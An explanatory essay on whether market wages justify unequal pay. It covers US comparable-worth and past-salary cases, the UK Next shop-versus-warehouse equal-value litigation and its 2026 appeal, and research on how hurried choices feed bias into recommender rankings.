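The court also refused to hold the state to its own study, partly because another study with different factors or points might reach a different result. For example, suppose a clerk's job earns 50% of the available points on each of Willis's first three criteria and 10% on working conditions, while a road worker's job earns 45% and 90%. The clerk's job scores higher, 292 points to 279. If working conditions were worth up to 100 points instead of 20, the road worker's job would score higher, 351 to 300. The ranking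 would reverse because someone judged working conditions to matter more, even though the jobs were the same.

The unions still got much of what they wanted through a settlement, which led the Ninth Circuit to dismiss a request for a larger panel of judges to rehear the case. The WFSE, one of the two unions, reports that a food service worker's monthly pay rose 48%, from $1,087 to $1,614. Elected officials could decide that the market undervalued women's work, even though judges would not require them to.

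The following year, in a case brought by nurses, typists and other employees of the state of Illinois, the Seventh Circuit similarly distinguished deliberate discrimination from "passive acceptance" of a market disparity. According to LSD.law, a comparable-worth study can still help prove deliberate discrimination when other evidence supports it. Such a study has not been enough on its own, and a later Seventh Circuit opinion published by FindLaw states that every court to consider comparable pay as a Title VII theory had rejected it.

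### The argument for market wages

The Seventh Circuit used the Illinois case to set out economists' objections to comparable worth. It compared wages to the prices of caviar and cabbage, which depend on how scarce each food is rather than how much people need it. Wages therefore reflect labor shortages, but a pay scale based only on points for skill and effort would not. The Ninth Circuit similarly said that a job's wage depends on the supply of willing workers and the strength of unions as well as the job's value to the employer.

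Supporters of comparable worth replied that unions, regulation, and workers' limited information and mobility also affect wages, so pay is a poor guide to scarcity. The Seventh Circuit thought this argument was especially strong for a public employer, which has less incentive than a private firm to use labor efficiently. Washington's surveys, for example, measured what other employers paid but not whether the state itself was short of nurses or clerks.

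The economists also argued that the gap should correct itself. If employers no longer keep women out of better-paid jobs, women will move into them until pay differs only by what it takes to fill each job. Those who don't move may have invested less in their careers because they expected to take time out for children. The court cited studies that explained "virtually the entire difference" between men's and women's hourly wages in this way. Blau and Kahn's later figures are less favorable to this view, since women still earned about 8% less than men after adjustments for experience and occupation. The other side replied that cultural and psychological barriers can outlast formal ones, because many women absorb men's expectations about which jobs suit women.

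Higher wages may also reduce employment. In the crowding example, 75 people worked in the first market for £12.50 and 85 in the second for £11.50. If a court raised pay in the second market to £12.50, employers there would want only 75 workers and ten people would lose their jobs. Opening the first market to women would instead bring both wages to £12 and keep everyone employed. The Seventh Circuit added that higher pay in traditionally female jobs would give women less reason to leave them.

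These drawbacks depend on competition among employers. In the earlier example of an employer with power over wages, each woman brought in £13.20 an hour and earned £11. The employer would still profit from every woman it employed at £12, so a legal minimum at that level need not eliminate any jobs. Whether comparable worth destroys jobs therefore depends partly on why the wage was low.

None of this shows that a market wage is fair. The strongest argument for deferring to it is that judges might do worse. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Spaulding v. University of Washington* (1984) that courts are "not competent to engage in a sweeping revision of market wage rates". The court has since overruled *Spaulding*, but the practical worry remains because a judge who rejects market wages needs another basis for weighing skill and discomfort.

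### Copying the last salary

The Equal Pay Act is also at issue when an employer pays two people differently for the same job because they earned different amounts before. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether past pay falls under the Act's exception for a "factor other than sex", so the same practice can be lawful in Illinois and unlawful in California.

Fresno County in California hired Aileen Rizo as a math consultant in 2009. The county set pay by adding 5% to a recruit's last salary and choosing the corresponding step on its pay scale. Rizo had two master's degrees and had started teaching in 1996, but this rule put her on the bottom step, at $62,133 a year. In 2012, she learned that a man newly hired for the same job was starting on step nine, at $79,088. She was the only woman among the consultants and earned less than all the others, although she had more education and experience.

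An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in her favor in *Aileen Rizo v. Jim Yovino* (2020). The Supreme Court had vacated the Ninth Circuit's 2018 opinion because the judge who wrote it died before its release. The majority in 2020 read the fourth exception in light of the other three. It reasoned that seniority, merit and production all concern the job, so any "other" factor must too. If any factor other than sex counted, Congress would have had no reason to list the first three exceptions.

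Past pay fails this test because it was set for a different job. If it reflects skill or experience, the employer can cite those directly. The majority held that the employer has to prove that sex played no part in the gap, and that a past wage cannot prove this given the country's long history of wage discrimination. It did not assume that any earlier employer had underpaid Rizo.

All eleven judges agreed that Rizo should win, but five rejected the majority's reasoning. Judge McKeown, writing for three of them, thought past pay should be admissible alongside factors such as education and experience. She gave the example of a stockbroker who gets half his salary as a bonus for excellent work, which makes his past pay good evidence of what he can do. She also feared that the ruling would discourage women from using a high salary to bargain for a higher one. The majority replied that employers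 may still discuss past pay and consider it when making an offer, but can't use it to defend the resulting gap in court, a position McKeown called "an indefensible contradiction".

The Seventh Circuit had taken nearly the opposite position in *Jenny Wernsing v. Department of Human Services, State of Illinois* (2005). The department offered recruits at least their previous salary, plus a raise where the pay scale allowed one. Wernsing had earned $1,925 a month and started at $2,478, the bottom of the scale. Charles Bingaman, hired at about the same time for the same work, had earned $3,399 and started at $3,739. Judge Easterbrook held that an employer's reason for paying differently must be something other than sex, but need not be a good one. He wrote that discrimination is an intentional wrong, while markets "are impersonal and have no intent". He accepted that women earn less on average,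 but thought this proved little, because many women spend more years raising children and so have less experience.

However, Easterbrook added that if sex discrimination had lowered wages in the jobs from which the department recruited, using those wages to set pay would perpetuate the discrimination and break the law. Wernsing offered no evidence that it had lowered them. When she asked for a raise, she said her old salary was low because she had worked for a small nonprofit.

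The two courts therefore agree that an employer may not justify a gap with a wage lowered by discrimination. They disagree about a wage whose history nobody has investigated. Under Easterbrook's rule, the worker has to prove that discrimination lowered it, which may require expert evidence about employers she has never worked for, so some discriminatory wages will be accepted as a justification. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the employer has to justify the gap without the past wage, even in cases where discrimination didn't affect it. Most wage records don't show why a wage was low, so many cases will depend on who has the burden of proof.

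Other courts have taken positions in between. *Textualism Canons Applied to Equal Pay Act “Factor Other Than Sex” Exception* (Rub, 2026) describes how the Federal Circuit joined them in *Boyer v. United States* (2024). In the earlier example, a retailer that added 5% to recruits' last wages offered a man £12.60 and an equally able woman £11.55. If they do the same job, the rules would apply roughly as follows.

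| Circuit | Can past pay justify the £1.05 gap? |
|---|---|
| Ninth | No, the retailer needs a reason related to the job |
| Tenth, Eleventh and Federal | Not by itself, but it may count alongside factors such as experience |
| Eighth | Sometimes, depending on why the retailer uses past pay |
| Seventh | Yes, unless she proves that discrimination lowered her old wage |

The Eighth Circuit's approach comes from *Taylor v. White* (2003), a case about an Army policy that let employees keep their old salaries when they were moved to lower-graded work. The court accepted the policy because it applied to everyone and had a purpose unrelated to sex.

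Mixing past pay with other factors can still preserve part of an unjustified gap. If the retailer based half of each offer on past pay and half on experience, and the man and woman were equally experienced, half of the original gap would remain and their experience could not explain it. The Ninth Circuit's majority objected that such a mixture only "waters down" past discrimination. It also argued that in the cases where other circuits had accepted mixtures, factors such as experience had actually justified the gap. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, sets a stricter standard in its manual. The employer should consider education and experience and conclude that the past salary accurately reflects the person's ability. This check would have exposed the problem in Rizo's case, because her past salary was low for her qualifications.

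The Second Circuit has moved away from the Ninth's position. In 1992 it required a job-related reason, warning that the exception would otherwise become a "gaping loophole". In *Eisenhauer v. Culinary Institute of America* (2023), it held that the federal Act contains no such requirement and that any factor other than sex qualifies. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, but Rub expects it to favor something like the Eighth Circuit's approach. Courts still accept some uses of past pay. Seyfarth's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a ruling that the US Postal Service could justify a gap with guidelines allowing offers up to 5% above a recruit's private-sector salary. Fresno County had also added 5%, but the Postal Service could cite its need to compete for staff. The state and city bans on asking about past pay avoid part of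 this argument, because the employer doesn't learn the figure unless the applicant volunteers it.

### A shortage of psychologists

A recent case involved something closer to a real shortage. In 2019 a school district in Monroe County, Tennessee, had four psychologists, but one was retiring and another was going part-time. Few people applied, and an administrator called the situation "desperate". The district hired a man who negotiated his pay. Two years later, when it already had four full-time psychologists, it offered Marina Debity a fifth position at a lower salary than his. She alleged that it withdrew the offer when she asked for equal pay.

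In April 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that the pay difference was due to a factor other than sex, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins' summary, *Sixth Circuit Upholds Pay Differential in Equal Pay Act Case*. The jury had also awarded Debity $195,000, but the courts threw out the award because it contradicted that finding. The appeals court accepted two independent explanations. The district had needed a psychologist much more urgently in 2019, and in 2021 it had little money because hiring an elementary school teacher took priority. Since the Act "does not outlaw incompetence", the court declined to ask whether the budget decision was wise.

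Corning and the school district both paid more to attract people who would not work for less, but Corning was short of men willing to work at women's wages, while the district was short of psychologists. In *Debity v. Monroe Cnty. Bd. of Educ.* (2025), the Sixth Circuit wrote that employers may not use supply and demand as an excuse to pay one sex less just because more of its members apply. A shortage is therefore a legitimate reason if the employer would have paid the same premium to a woman who applied at the same time. The court left the jury to decide whether the district would have done so, and the jury had to rely largely on the administrator's account. One of the three judges agreed only with the result and wrote separately.

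Even a fair premium can outlast the shortage that justified it. The district no longer urgently needed psychologists in 2021, but that did not entitle Debity to the pay the man had negotiated in 2019. If both later moved to an employer that set salaries by past pay, he would still earn more than Debity, even if that employer had never had a shortage. The new employer's records would show two psychologists doing the same work for different pay, but not that the gap began with a retirement in Tennessee.

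## Can the market justify unequal pay for work of equal value in Britain?

Shop staff in Britain can claim the same pay as warehouse staff, a claim that American law mostly rules out. Under the Equality Act 2010, a woman has a right to terms as good as those of a man with the same employer if their work is of equal value, even if their jobs are different. The employer can avoid equalizing their pay by proving a "material factor" defense, and several large retailers argue that the market rate is such a factor. In September 2026 an appeal tribunal accepted much of this argument from Next, a clothing chain whose wages resemble those of the retailer that pays shop staff £11 and warehouse staff £12.

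### How the defense works

The Employment Tribunal's *Reserved Judgment* (2024) in the Next case explains who has to prove what.

1. The woman shows that her work is of equal value to that of a better-paid man. The Act then adds a "sex equality clause" to her contract, which gives her his better terms unless the employer has a defense.
2. The employer has to prove what caused the difference in pay, and that this cause is a significant difference between her case and his. An employer who simply can't remember the reason loses.
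3. The employer also has to prove that the reason was not her sex. If sex influenced the decision, even unconsciously, this is direct discrimination and nothing can justify it.
4. The woman can then show that the employer's reason puts women at a particular disadvantage, which makes it potentially indirect discrimination. If she can't show this, the employer wins, however poor its reason.
5. If she can, the employer has to prove that relying on that reason was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

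A legitimate aim is a real need of the business, and saving money alone does not count. To be proportionate, the measure has to serve the aim, be reasonably necessary for it, and matter enough to outweigh the harm to women. For example, if the retailer could have filled its warehouse posts at £11.50, a staff shortage would not make the rest of the £1 gap necessary. The tribunal applies the test to each term of the contract separately, so an employer can win on basic pay and lose on paid breaks.

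The last two steps make British law stricter than Judge Easterbrook's approach in Illinois, because a British employer can lose even if it did not intend to discriminate.

### Earlier rulings on the market

The first equal pay cases largely rejected market forces as a justification for unequal pay. In *Clay Cross v. Fletcher* (1978), a company paid a female clerk £35 a week and a man doing the same work £43, to match his previous wage. The Court of Appeal ruled for the woman. Lord Denning said that an employer could not defend unequal pay by arguing that the man had asked for more or that the woman had accepted less, because allowing such excuses would make the law useless.

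The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, was more receptive to market arguments in *Rainey v. Greater Glasgow Health Board* (1986). The board was setting up a service to fit artificial limbs and needed experienced staff from private firms. It let them keep their higher private pay but put the people it hired directly, including Rainey, on the ordinary public scale. The recruits from private firms all happened to be men. The Lords accepted the difference because the board could not have started the service without these recruits, and because Rainey was earning the normal rate.

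*Enderby v. Frenchay Health Authority* (1993) concerned speech therapists, almost all of them women, who were paid less than pharmacists, most of them men. The European Court of Justice, whose rulings then bound British courts, held that reliable statistics showing such a gap can be enough to require the employer to justify it. It also held that a shortage of candidates can justify only the part of a gap that it explains. If the retailer had to pay warehouse staff 30p more because of a shortage, it would need another reason for the remaining 70p. If nobody can measure that part exactly, the court has to judge whether the shortage mattered enough to justify all or some of the gap.

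In *North Yorkshire County Council v. Ratcliffe* (1995), an employer failed to justify unequal pay by pointing to the market. A job evaluation had rated the work of the council's catering staff, nearly all women, as equivalent to that of men in manual jobs. The law then made the council compete with private companies for the catering work. A rival paid its staff less, so the council cut the women's wages to match. The tribunal that first heard the case accepted that the council was "over a barrel", but found that the women would go on working for less because childcare left them no real alternative. The House of Lords restored that tribunal's ruling in the women's favor.

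The Glasgow board raised some people's pay above the normal scale because it could not recruit them otherwise. The Yorkshire council cut women's pay below a level it had already accepted as equal because the market allowed it to. Both employers were responding to the market and had a pressing business reason.

Later judges read *Ratcliffe* narrowly. In a case about hospital cleaners in Newcastle, they held that paying the going rate in a mostly female labor market is not automatically direct discrimination. A tribunal has to ask whether the people who set the pay knew that these were women's rates and were willing to take advantage of that.

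### Next's shops and warehouses

The claim against Next began in 2018 and grew to include 3,540 sales consultants. In *The Wheels of Equal Pay Move Slowly* (George, 2024), Elizabeth George, a lawyer for the claimants, describes how independent experts compared the sales consultants' job with that of warehouse operatives on eleven demands. The experts rated the jobs equal in value, and the tribunal agreed. Next then had to explain why warehouse operatives earned 92p an hour more in basic pay in 2012, and still 38p more in 2023. The Employment Tribunal's figures show that the two jobs had very different labor markets.

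| | Shops | Warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of Next's staff, 2012–2023 | 77.5% | 47.2% |
| Applicants per vacancy at Next | 33 (2019) | 2.5 to 2.7 (2019–2022) |
| Next's staff on under 30 hours a week | 96% | 37% (from 2016) |
| Change in demand across the whole market | −18% | +23% |

As customers moved online, Next closed shops and expanded its warehouses in Yorkshire, where Amazon and other companies were also hiring. In 2020 Amazon parked a truck opposite one of Next's sites, with a large screen advertising jobs. A 2019 presentation by a Next manager compared recruitment to a leaking bucket because 76 of every 100 new warehouse staff left within a year. Next turned to agencies and brought in workers from Poland and Bulgaria.

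Next also tried to recruit its own shop staff for warehouse work. In 2017 it offered temporary jobs to 1,371 of them who lived within traveling distance, at £10 an hour for day shifts when the average shop rate was £7.50. It filled 20 of 60 vacancies, and only 14 people completed the fourth week. In 2021 it offered warehouse jobs to 25,000 shop staff across the country, and 44 showed interest. Next argued that 99.8% of its sales consultants were unwilling to do warehouse work or uninterested in it.

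The 2017 result suggests that many shop workers disliked the work or could not fit it around their lives, but the 99.8% figure is much weaker evidence. Next's warehouses are in Yorkshire, and the seven people who accepted the 2021 offer had to relocate. Reading the figure as a revealed preference would confuse not wanting to move house with not wanting to work in a warehouse. Helen Cherry, one of the three lead claimants, said that she preferred shop work but would have considered a local Next warehouse for a lot more money.

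### Why the tribunal rejected direct discrimination

The claimants argued that Next's managers knew that most shop staff were women who needed part-time hours, and took advantage of it. Next's head of human resources for its shops replied that pay depended on the competition in retail. The tribunal believed him. It found that "gender did not enter into the equation" and that Next would have kept costs down in the same way if most shop staff had been men. In 2017, for instance, Next had worsened the terms for new recruits in its warehouses, where most workers were men.

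The tribunal did not find Next's approach satisfactory. The managers had no training in equal pay, had never carried out an equal pay audit, and had never considered whether the rates they copied might have discrimination built into them. This mattered little at the third step, which concerns the managers' reasons. A manager who never thinks about workers' sex can pass that step while copying a rate that came from other people's ideas about women's work.

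The claimants also tried to prove that the market itself was biased. Alex Bryson, a professor of quantitative social science, argued that employers can underpay shop staff because many women can't travel far and need short hours, an example of the monopsony power described earlier. Lynne Pettinger, a sociologist, argued that employers treat skills such as dealing with customers as natural in women and so don't pay for them. Both did poorly as witnesses. Bryson had cited articles without mentioning findings that went against him, and Pettinger had not disclosed that she had worked undercover in a Next shop for her doctorate.

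The tribunal said that many of the experts' points might be valid, but it was not satisfied that they "probably are". Next's announcement after the appeal overstated this by saying that the tribunal had rejected the experts' theories. The tribunal did accept that women's caring responsibilities limit the hours they can offer, and that employers can pay less for flexible daytime work because so many people want it. It therefore left the market's history largely unproven, without finding that it was fair.

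Indirect discrimination was easier to show. The retailer Next pointed out that men were only 53% of its warehouse staff, and that women had been the majority there in 2002. But Next based warehouse pay on the wider warehouse market, where more than 80% of workers were men. This, together with the share of women in the shops and the evidence about part-time work, was enough to require Next to justify the pay gap.

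### The fear of a "trump card"

The 2024 tribunal accepted that Next had to pay the warehouse rate to get enough warehouse staff. But the only reason it found for paying shop staff less was to save money, and Next could have afforded to pay them the same. Since saving money is not a legitimate aim, the defense failed.

The tribunal added that Next would have lost even if its aim had been legitimate, because the business need was not great enough to outweigh the harm to women. According to the law firm TLT's *Next store workers win equal pay claims*, the tribunal feared that if market forces were a "trump card", low pay caused by indirect discrimination could be "lawfully sustained in perpetuity". The claimants' lawyers estimated that Next might owe up to £30 million.

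Next did justify several bonuses, including one for productivity. In one example from the judgment, a worker who opened 258 cartons an hour instead of 165 earned £2.50 more and saved the company £3.87. Next had measured the output it was paying for, but it had no comparable way to measure work in the shops.

### A different question on appeal

Mr Justice Bourne reversed the ruling on basic pay on September 7, 2026. According to his summary, reprinted in Employment Cases Update's *1) Next Retail Ltd 2) Next Distribution Ltd v Thandi and others* (2026), Next had to justify paying the warehouse staff more, but did not have to justify leaving the claimants' pay below the warehouse rate.

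Which wage the court asks the employer to explain almost decides the case. If it asks why shop staff get £11 rather than £12, the answer will nearly always be cost, because £11 already attracts enough of them. The employer would then lose, however good its reason for paying £12 in the warehouse. If the court asks why warehouse staff get £12, the employer may be able to point to a shortage of workers and win, but then nobody has to examine why £11 is enough to recruit shop staff.

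Bourne based the change on an earlier Court of Appeal ruling, *Heskett*, which requires tribunals to describe an employer's aim fairly and as a whole. Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next’s appeal against equal pay claims* quotes his conclusion that Next paid the higher warehouse rate "not because of gender but because of recruitment and retention factors". Saving money was only part of the reason Next did not raise shop pay too. An aim does not become illegitimate because the employer could have afforded to spend its money differently.

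Bourne also rejected the tribunal's one-paragraph reasoning on proportionality. The tribunal had wanted an especially compelling reason before accepting market forces. Solicitors Journal's *Next Retail v Thandi* reports that Bourne found this inconsistent with *Enderby*, which treats a shortage as an ordinary justification. He thought "trump card" misdescribed Next's case, since Next was not paying warehouse staff more simply because they tend to earn more. He agreed that following the market in that way could entrench discrimination. Paying more to recruit might also help preserve high wages in a sector that men once dominated, but "that was not all that it was doing".

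The claimants had cross-appealed, arguing that an employer who relies on market rates should have to prove that the market is free of sex bias, or else be liable for direct discrimination. Bourne dismissed this argument, so employers have to prove their own reasons, but not how the market rates for the two jobs came to differ.

### Night work and paid breaks

Next still lost on three terms. The results on the main terms now stand as follows.

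| Term | 2024 tribunal | 2026 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | Not justified | Justified |
| One-off pay awards and long-service awards | Not justified | Justified |
| Sunday premium | Not justified | Disputed |
| Night premium, overtime premium and paid breaks | Not justified | Not justified |
| Productivity and attendance bonuses | Justified | Unchanged |

*Next successfully appeals equal pay ruling* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains why Next failed on the three terms. Warehouse staff earned a night premium from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Shop staff earned theirs only from midnight to 5 a.m., and Next had removed the hour from 5 to 6 a.m. solely to save money. It had also removed shop staff's overtime premium, and had ended their paid rest breaks to fund a rise in the minimum wage. None of these cuts helped Next recruit warehouse staff.

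On these terms, the gap arose because Next took something away from shop staff, so cost is still the reason for it, even under the new question. This is close to what happened with the Yorkshire council. The reasoning also makes the result depend heavily on history. A retailer with exactly the same contracts might win if it had never offered its shop staff paid breaks, because it could say that it introduced them in the warehouse to attract recruits.

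Someone who earns £11 an hour and has an unpaid half-hour break in an eight-hour shift loses £5.50, or about 69p for each hour at work. That is more than the 38p gap in basic pay in 2023, although many shop shifts are much shorter.

Lawyers disagree about the Sunday premium. Lewis Silkin lists it among the terms that Next justified. Leigh Day's *Appeal Tribunal leaves core equal pay findings intact* (2026), a statement from the claimants' law firm, says the original tribunal still has to decide it. Solicitors Journal reports that the tribunal had not given adequate reasons on this point, which fits Leigh Day's account better.

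### Is the argument circular?

George says that Next pays market rates in both its shops and its warehouses, and that the mostly male warehouse market pays more for work of equal value. She objects that if paying the market rate is a sufficient defense, "the very market conditions that give rise to the discrimination" also make it legal.

Bourne required an employer to show more than a market rate. It also needs evidence that it would struggle to find or keep staff if it paid less. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because most employers who pay the market rate do so for fear of losing people. But it would still prevent some employers from using the market to justify unequal pay. For example, a warehouse with 30 applicants for every job could not plausibly claim that it had to pay more than the shop.

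Next replies that employers must be able to pay what it takes to recruit, without having to raise the pay of other staff where there is no need. There is strong evidence that Next needed to pay warehouse staff more, and little of that need seems to come from past discrimination. Next was short of warehouse staff because online shopping grew and Amazon moved in. The warehouse jobs were also open to women, who did nearly half of them. More than half of the posts were part-time, and nobody had to work nights.

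But the objection applies mainly to the shop wage. A need for warehouse staff explains why they earn £12 but not why shop staff earn £11. Paying everyone £12 would meet that need just as well, unless warehouse staff then left for the shops. Shop wages can stay low because there are about 30 applicants for each vacancy, and the tribunal accepted that many women seek these jobs because childcare rules out other hours. If some of those applicants are there because women's options are unfairly limited, the low shop wage has an unfair cause, even if the warehouse shortage is real.

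A shortage of warehouse staff alone also poorly explains how the gap changed over time. Next's managers said that recruitment became much harder from about 2017, yet the gap was widest in 2012 and shrank to 38p by 2023. Next's economic expert attributed the narrowing to the minimum wage, which raised shop pay faster than warehouse pay. Next could fairly answer that shop pay would have fallen further behind without the minimum wage, and that it was also using bonuses to attract warehouse staff. Even so, the size of the gap is a poor measure of the shortage in any given year.

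Next also warned that losing the case would threaten many of its shops. The tribunal's figures make this hard to believe for basic pay alone. Sales consultants worked about 16.5 million hours in 2023, so another 38p an hour would have cost roughly £6 million before payroll taxes. The shops made a profit of £241 million that year. Weaker shops might still have closed, and equalizing other terms would have cost more. But under Bourne's ruling, Next did not need to show that it couldn't afford the increase.

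Its argument about outsourcing is better. Under equal pay law, workers can generally compare their pay only with that of people who work for the same employer or group. If a retailer hires a contractor to run its warehouses, its shop workers can't compare their pay with that of the warehouse staff. A strict rule could therefore push retailers to outsource, which would leave shop wages unchanged.

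A genuine need to recruit therefore rebuts the claim that Next paid warehouse staff more because of sex, but not the claim that past unfairness holds down shop wages. As in the Washington State case, clearing the employer of blame does not make the wage fair. Next's shop staff now lawfully earn less than its warehouse staff, even though a tribunal found the two jobs to be of equal value and Next never appealed that finding.

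Lewis Silkin warns employers that equal percentage raises widen even a justified pay gap each year. If wages of £11 and £12 both rise by 3% a year, the £1 gap becomes about £1.34 after ten years, whether or not the labour shortage that justified it has lasted.

### Claims still to come

In September 2026 the claimants said they would appeal on basic pay, and Next said it would seek permission to appeal on paid breaks and the other terms on which it had lost. More than 6,000 people have joined the litigation. *Market forces prevail in Next equal pay appeal*, by the law firm Forsters, notes that the same question is central to claims against Tesco, Asda, Morrisons and Sainsbury's.

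About 60,000 people, most of them women who work in its shops, are suing Tesco, and they value their claims in the billions of pounds. Tesco wanted the Supreme Court to consider whether equal value depends on what each person actually does or on a general description of the role. The UK Supreme Court's *Tesco Stores Limited (Appellant) v Ms K Element and others (Respondents)* (2026) records that the judges refused on September 29 to hear the appeal. The case did not concern market rates, so it does not affect Bourne's ruling.

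The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *K Element & Ors v Tesco Stores Limited* (2025) lists a hearing on Tesco's market defense between March and June 2026, and a further hearing on equal value in 2027. The judgment also dealt with a dispute over what economists could testify about, including whether Tesco had the power to set or influence market wages. The appeal tribunal held that the employment judge should have identified the issues in the case before allowing this evidence. Tesco's influence over wages could matter a great deal, because a company that helped set the market rate can hardly claim it had no choice but to pay it.

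The GMB trade union's *60,000 Asda workers begin final stage £1.2 billion case* reports that the third and last stage of the equal pay case against Asda is under way. This case may test direct discrimination more severely than the Next case did. The Next claimants had submitted an Asda briefing paper from 2011 that described most shop staff as part-time women earning a second income, and most distribution staff as men who were their households' main earners. The tribunal thought it unlikely that anyone at Next had seen the paper, and left it for the judges in the Asda case. The paper doesn't prove that Asda set wages on this basis. If other evidence shows that it did, a shortage of warehouse staff will not be a defense.

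## Do hurried, constrained or prejudiced choices show what people value?

Next's shop staff had accepted shop wages, and very few of them volunteered to work in the warehouse. How much such choices reveal about what people value depends partly on how they came to make them. Someone in a hurry may act on a prejudice that she would reject on reflection, and someone with few options may take a job that she would leave if she could get a better one. Other choices accurately reflect a person's desire for someone else to do worse.

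### Choosing in a hurry

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats, learns her preferences and keeps the kitchen stocked. If she eats potato chips late at night and regrets it every morning, the pantry will keep buying chips. Its predictions will be excellent because she will keep eating them, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the problem.

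Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, apply this idea to prejudice. An automatic choice is a quick one made with little deliberation, and psychologists have found that stereotypes and gut reactions affect such choices more than careful ones. A system trained on automatic choices should therefore pick up more bias. Agan and colleagues model a person deciding whether to click on a post:

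P(click) = exp(u(1 − bg)) / (1 + exp(u(1 − bg)))

Here u is what the post is worth to the user, and g is 1 if the post's author is in another group (the out-group) and 0 if the author is in the user's own group. The strength of the bias, b, is larger for fast choices than for slow ones. Without b, this is the noisy-choice formula from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to whether the user clicks.

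If a post's value to the user, u, is 1, she clicks on it 73% of the time when it comes from her own group. If her bias against out-group posts, b, is 0.1 when she takes her time and 0.5 when she hurries, she clicks on an equally valuable out-group post 71% of the time when unhurried and 62% when hurried. A learner that ignores b will infer from her hurried clicks that she values the out-group post half as much as the own-group post.

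As written, the formula works only for posts that people click more than half the time. For less attractive posts, u is negative, and shrinking it toward zero makes a click more likely. Subtracting a fixed amount for out-group posts would fix this without changing the argument.

To test the idea, Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four movies from a list of recommendations. Each recommender had a randomly assigned name that suggested a race and gender. Participants in the rushed condition had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group, and rushed participants were 3.1 points more likely. For comparison, they chose about 18% of movies recommended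 by people outside their group.

The relevant test of the theory is the 1.7-point difference between the conditions, but the estimates are so imprecise that it could be chance. A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not support the theory. Their preference for own-group recommenders was 0.8 points when they were not rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

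The researchers then trained programs to rank the movies, using either rushed or unhurried choices, and tested both on the same people. In the first experiment, the program trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than out-group ones, compared with about one place for the program trained on unhurried choices. In the second experiment, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, although the choices themselves had shown no clear bias.

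Ranking can magnify a small bias because a program has data on only some of what affects people's choices. Suppose posts from a user's own group have a click rate one percentage point higher, on average, than out-group posts. Click rates also vary within each group, with a standard deviation of one point from differences the program can measure, such as topic, and five points from differences it can't. If these differences are normally distributed, a random own-group post will have a higher true click rate than a random out-group post about 56% of the time. But the program's ranking leaves out the differences it can't measure, so it will place the own-group post higher 76% of the time.

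Agan and colleagues take the second experiment's rankings as a sign that a program can reveal bias too faint to detect in people's choices. Chance could also explain the rankings, because a program that receives the recommender's race and gender will turn a chance difference in its training data into a consistent difference in rank. The people it ranks lower are disadvantaged under either explanation.

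Larger experiments may settle the matter. In a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*, Agan et al. (2025) planned two studies of 1,600 white men each. Rushed participants would have five minutes in one study and one minute in the other. They designed the studies to detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unhurried participants, so even these could miss an effect as small as the original 1.7. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results, and EconPapers' *Details about Diag Davenport*, updated in April 2026, lists only the 2023 version of the paper.

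### Scrolling and adding friends

Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook systems. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and in a survey of 300 users, people reported putting more thought into those decisions. Participants shared their screens while researchers noted the apparent race (in India, the religion) of the people behind the first 60 posts or suggestions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post. The table shows the advantage of own-group content after adjusting for these ratings.

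| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 places (662 users) | None detectable, and at most about 0.19 places (436 users) |
| India, Hindus and Muslims (200 users) | 1.11 places | About 0.2 places, but possibly as much as 0.84 |

American users' own ratings showed no clear preference for own-group posts. Own-group friends had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, but 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them. Among 104 users whose recent activity the researchers recorded, own-group friends had written 59.9% of the last ten posts that users had reacted to or commented on. If Facebook learns from such reactions, it shows out-group friends' posts lower down, and users then pass over them more often.

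Participants may have hidden their prejudice when rating posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study concerned race, and that none of the 50 they asked about its purpose guessed it. They add that hiding prejudice should have distorted the results for friend suggestions too. This second reply is weak because, for friend suggestions, the researchers asked how familiar the person was, and people have little reason to lie about that.

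The different questions also complicate the main comparison. People can be familiar with someone without wanting to be their friend, and they are likely to be more familiar with members of their own group, so adjusting for familiarity could hide a bias in the friend suggestions. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems differ in other ways and that they don't know how Facebook's programs work. The audits are good evidence that News Feed favored own-group posts more than users said they wanted, but much weaker evidence that haste was the reason.

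If haste is the reason, a platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn for which kinds of posts clicks are misleading, and correct everyone's rankings. It could also compare behaviors that involve different amounts of thought. Suppose users favor own-group posts by 10 points in what they linger over and by 6 points in what they comment on, and that lingering scores 0.8 for automaticity in a survey while commenting scores 0.4. Extending a straight line through these results to zero automaticity gives 2 points, an estimate of the preference users would show if they deliberated fully, though the actual relationship may not be linear.

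An employer's records similarly range from quick choices, such as which résumés recruiters click on, to slow ones, such as whom a panel hires after an hour's discussion. The theory implies that the panel's decisions are a better guide to what people value, though Agan and colleagues did not study hiring. But people can also discriminate when they have time to think. In the model, b can be above zero even for slow choices, and Corning kept its day inspectors' wages low through decades of negotiation.

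### Is the slower choice the real one?

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi gave a general argument for looking past hasty behavior. He distinguished people's manifest preferences, which they show in what they do, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought a moral theory should count only true preferences, but insisted that these are still the person's own. In his view, something a person wants can be bad for her only if it conflicts with something she wants more deeply.

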